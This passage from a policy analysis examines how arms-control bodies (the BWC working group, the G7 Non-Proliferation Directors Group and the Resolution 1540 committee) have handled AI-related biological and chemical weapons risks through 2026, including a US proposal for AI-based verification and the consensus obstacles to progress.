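The BWC has no equivalent of the OPCW, so most of the relevant work has happened in a working group on strengthening the convention. Members created the group at their 2022 review conference, a year before Bletchley, and gave it seven subjects to cover, including scientific developments, verification and national laws. The group decides by consensus.

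In October 2025 the chair of the BWC Working Group circulated the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Its recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" but do not mention AI by name. One asks members to develop national measures against the misuse of biology arising from such technologies, taking "relevant international instruments" into account. A government could read that phrase as covering Resolution 1540, but would have to read it much more loosely to include a political declaration from an AI summit.

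The draft's most useful proposal for AI is a science advisory mechanism. Every member could nominate one expert to a review group, and a smaller committee of up to 25 specialists would turn the group's annual review into findings and advice. The committee could also propose temporary groups on single topics, much as the OPCW's advisers did for AI. But under the October draft, a review conference would have to choose the broad themes by consensus, so a single member could keep AI off the list. The next review conference is in 2027.

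In February 2024 IAP, a global network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as a mock scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), with AI as its subject. They concluded that AI needed continuous review. The meeting took place after the Bletchley summit and three months before the Seoul summit. Bletchley may have made AI a more obvious choice of topic, though IAP describes the meeting as a test of how scientific advice to the BWC could work.

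CBW Events, which reports on the talks from Geneva, reported that members had agreed on about half of the draft by the end of the December 2025 session. In August 2026 the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened the next-to-last session by mentioning recent reports that scientists had used AI to design new viruses. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. By the end of that week, members had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

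The talks may be further from success than that percentage suggests. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional until members accept the whole report, and the remaining text covers old disputes over export controls and verification. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The final session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. António Guterres gave his warning about AI on its opening day.

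The daily accounts of the August session do not mention an AI summit. Much of the negotiation was private, so someone may have brought one up there.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had rejected the last draft verification agreement in 2001. Trump linked the idea to risky virus research, which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic, and did not refer to the AI summits. He wanted to use AI to catch people making weapons, while ministers in Seoul had worried that it might help them.

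The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the proposal a "window of opportunity" and noted that Russia had described it as "brilliant". But the White House published no plan. The fullest account of what followed, The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the BWC talks in December and held a lunchtime event instead.

At that event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI could support the convention by helping governments complete their annual transparency reports, flagging worrying research, detecting an attack early and improving the screening of DNA orders. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not mention AI in his closing call for effective verification. The members' own meeting lasted only that day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

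Most of DiNanno's examples are sensible, but they are not verification. If an AI system compared a country's transparency reports with its scientific publications and found a laboratory missing from the reports, the country could call the omission a clerical error, and no international inspector would have the right to visit. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues more generally that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, though it could increase trust by helping them collect and compare information. SIPRI (2026) likewise examines AI as support for the convention's existing functions, and lists data quality and human oversight among the problems to solve.

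The United States is not known to have released a detailed plan since. The CBW Events reports from August 2026 do not mention the proposal, but they record that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft's section on verification. The draft would set up another working group to develop verification measures and report to the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032. If the United States wants to present an AI system, that group would be the natural place to do so.

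### The G7's weapons officials

The G7 could connect AI policy with weapons policy through its own Non-Proliferation Directors Group, which coordinates the seven governments' positions on weapons of mass destruction. The same governments had listed CBRN weapons first among the risks in the Hiroshima code.

The G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group issued a long statement in spring 2024, about six months after the Hiroshima code. Its section on AI is mainly about armed forces using AI responsibly, and a paragraph on biotechnology mentions AI chiefly as something that could help solve global problems. The directors commended the Global Partnership, a 31-member, G7-led programme that funds work against CBRN weapons, for paying more attention to threats from AI. They did not mention the code or repeat its concern about lower barriers for non-state actors.

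That August, the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025) included AI among the technologies with possible uses in weapons of mass destruction and promised to reduce the risks, partly through the Global Partnership, but it did not mention the code either. The G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2026) limited its April statement to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Global Partnership held a three-day workshop on new technologies in June 2025, with weapons specialists and people from technology companies. The rapporteur's account, Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), describes existing efforts as "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". The account shows some of the same disconnection, since it suggests that the Partnership adopt principles for responsible technology across CBRN without mentioning that the G7 had published a code for AI developers 20 months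 earlier. It mentions AI safety institutes only once, describing them as designed to "compel" companies to share information, although the British and American institutes have relied on voluntary access.

### The committee on Resolution 1540

It is unclear whether the Security Council committee that monitors Resolution 1540 has ever discussed the Seoul citation. Thomas Wuchte complained that the committee was reluctant to discuss trade controls on new technologies, so such a discussion would probably have been difficult. In 2024, the G7 directors praised the Global Partnership's work on AI and marked the resolution's twentieth anniversary in the next paragraph, but missed the opportunity to connect the two.

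### Why the link is weak

The need for consensus is probably the biggest obstacle at the BWC. Neither Russia nor Iran endorsed the Bletchley or Seoul texts, and either could block a reference to them. Even a voluntary text from outside the convention is hard to cite, as the August 2026 talks showed. The October draft had welcomed the Tianjin guidelines, a model code of conduct for scientists. In August the United States proposed deleting that sentence, Iran wanted members only to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". A reference to an AI summit could meet similar objections.

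The summits' focus on civil uses of AI is a less convincing explanation. It may have encouraged diplomats to treat the summits as technology policy and look to the military AI meetings on weapons issues, as Ahn did in the speech. But commercial chatbots are civil products, and the OPCW spends much of its time on civilian chemical plants.

The Seoul ministers did not ask anyone to take their statement to the treaty bodies. The OPCW's scientists were already working on AI and may not have needed the ministers to prompt them.

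The treaty bodies matter less to governments that have AI companies to regulate or an institute that can test models. The conventions and Resolution 1540 require each government to act through its own laws, and the OPCW cannot fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. The EU, California and New York wrote rules on CBRN risk without help from any treaty body. But most members of the two conventions have neither AI companies to regulate nor an institute that can test models. They would gain most from the OPCW's proposed list of indicators, or from its plan to pair countries that are advanced in AI with those that are not.

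Any BWC member can also submit a working paper without consensus, and the October draft encourages members to use such papers to describe their national approaches to new technologies. A country that endorsed the Seoul statement could explain how its institute tests models for biological misuse, or how its law on assisting weapons work applies to an AI developer. When the August 2026 session opened, members had submitted one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.
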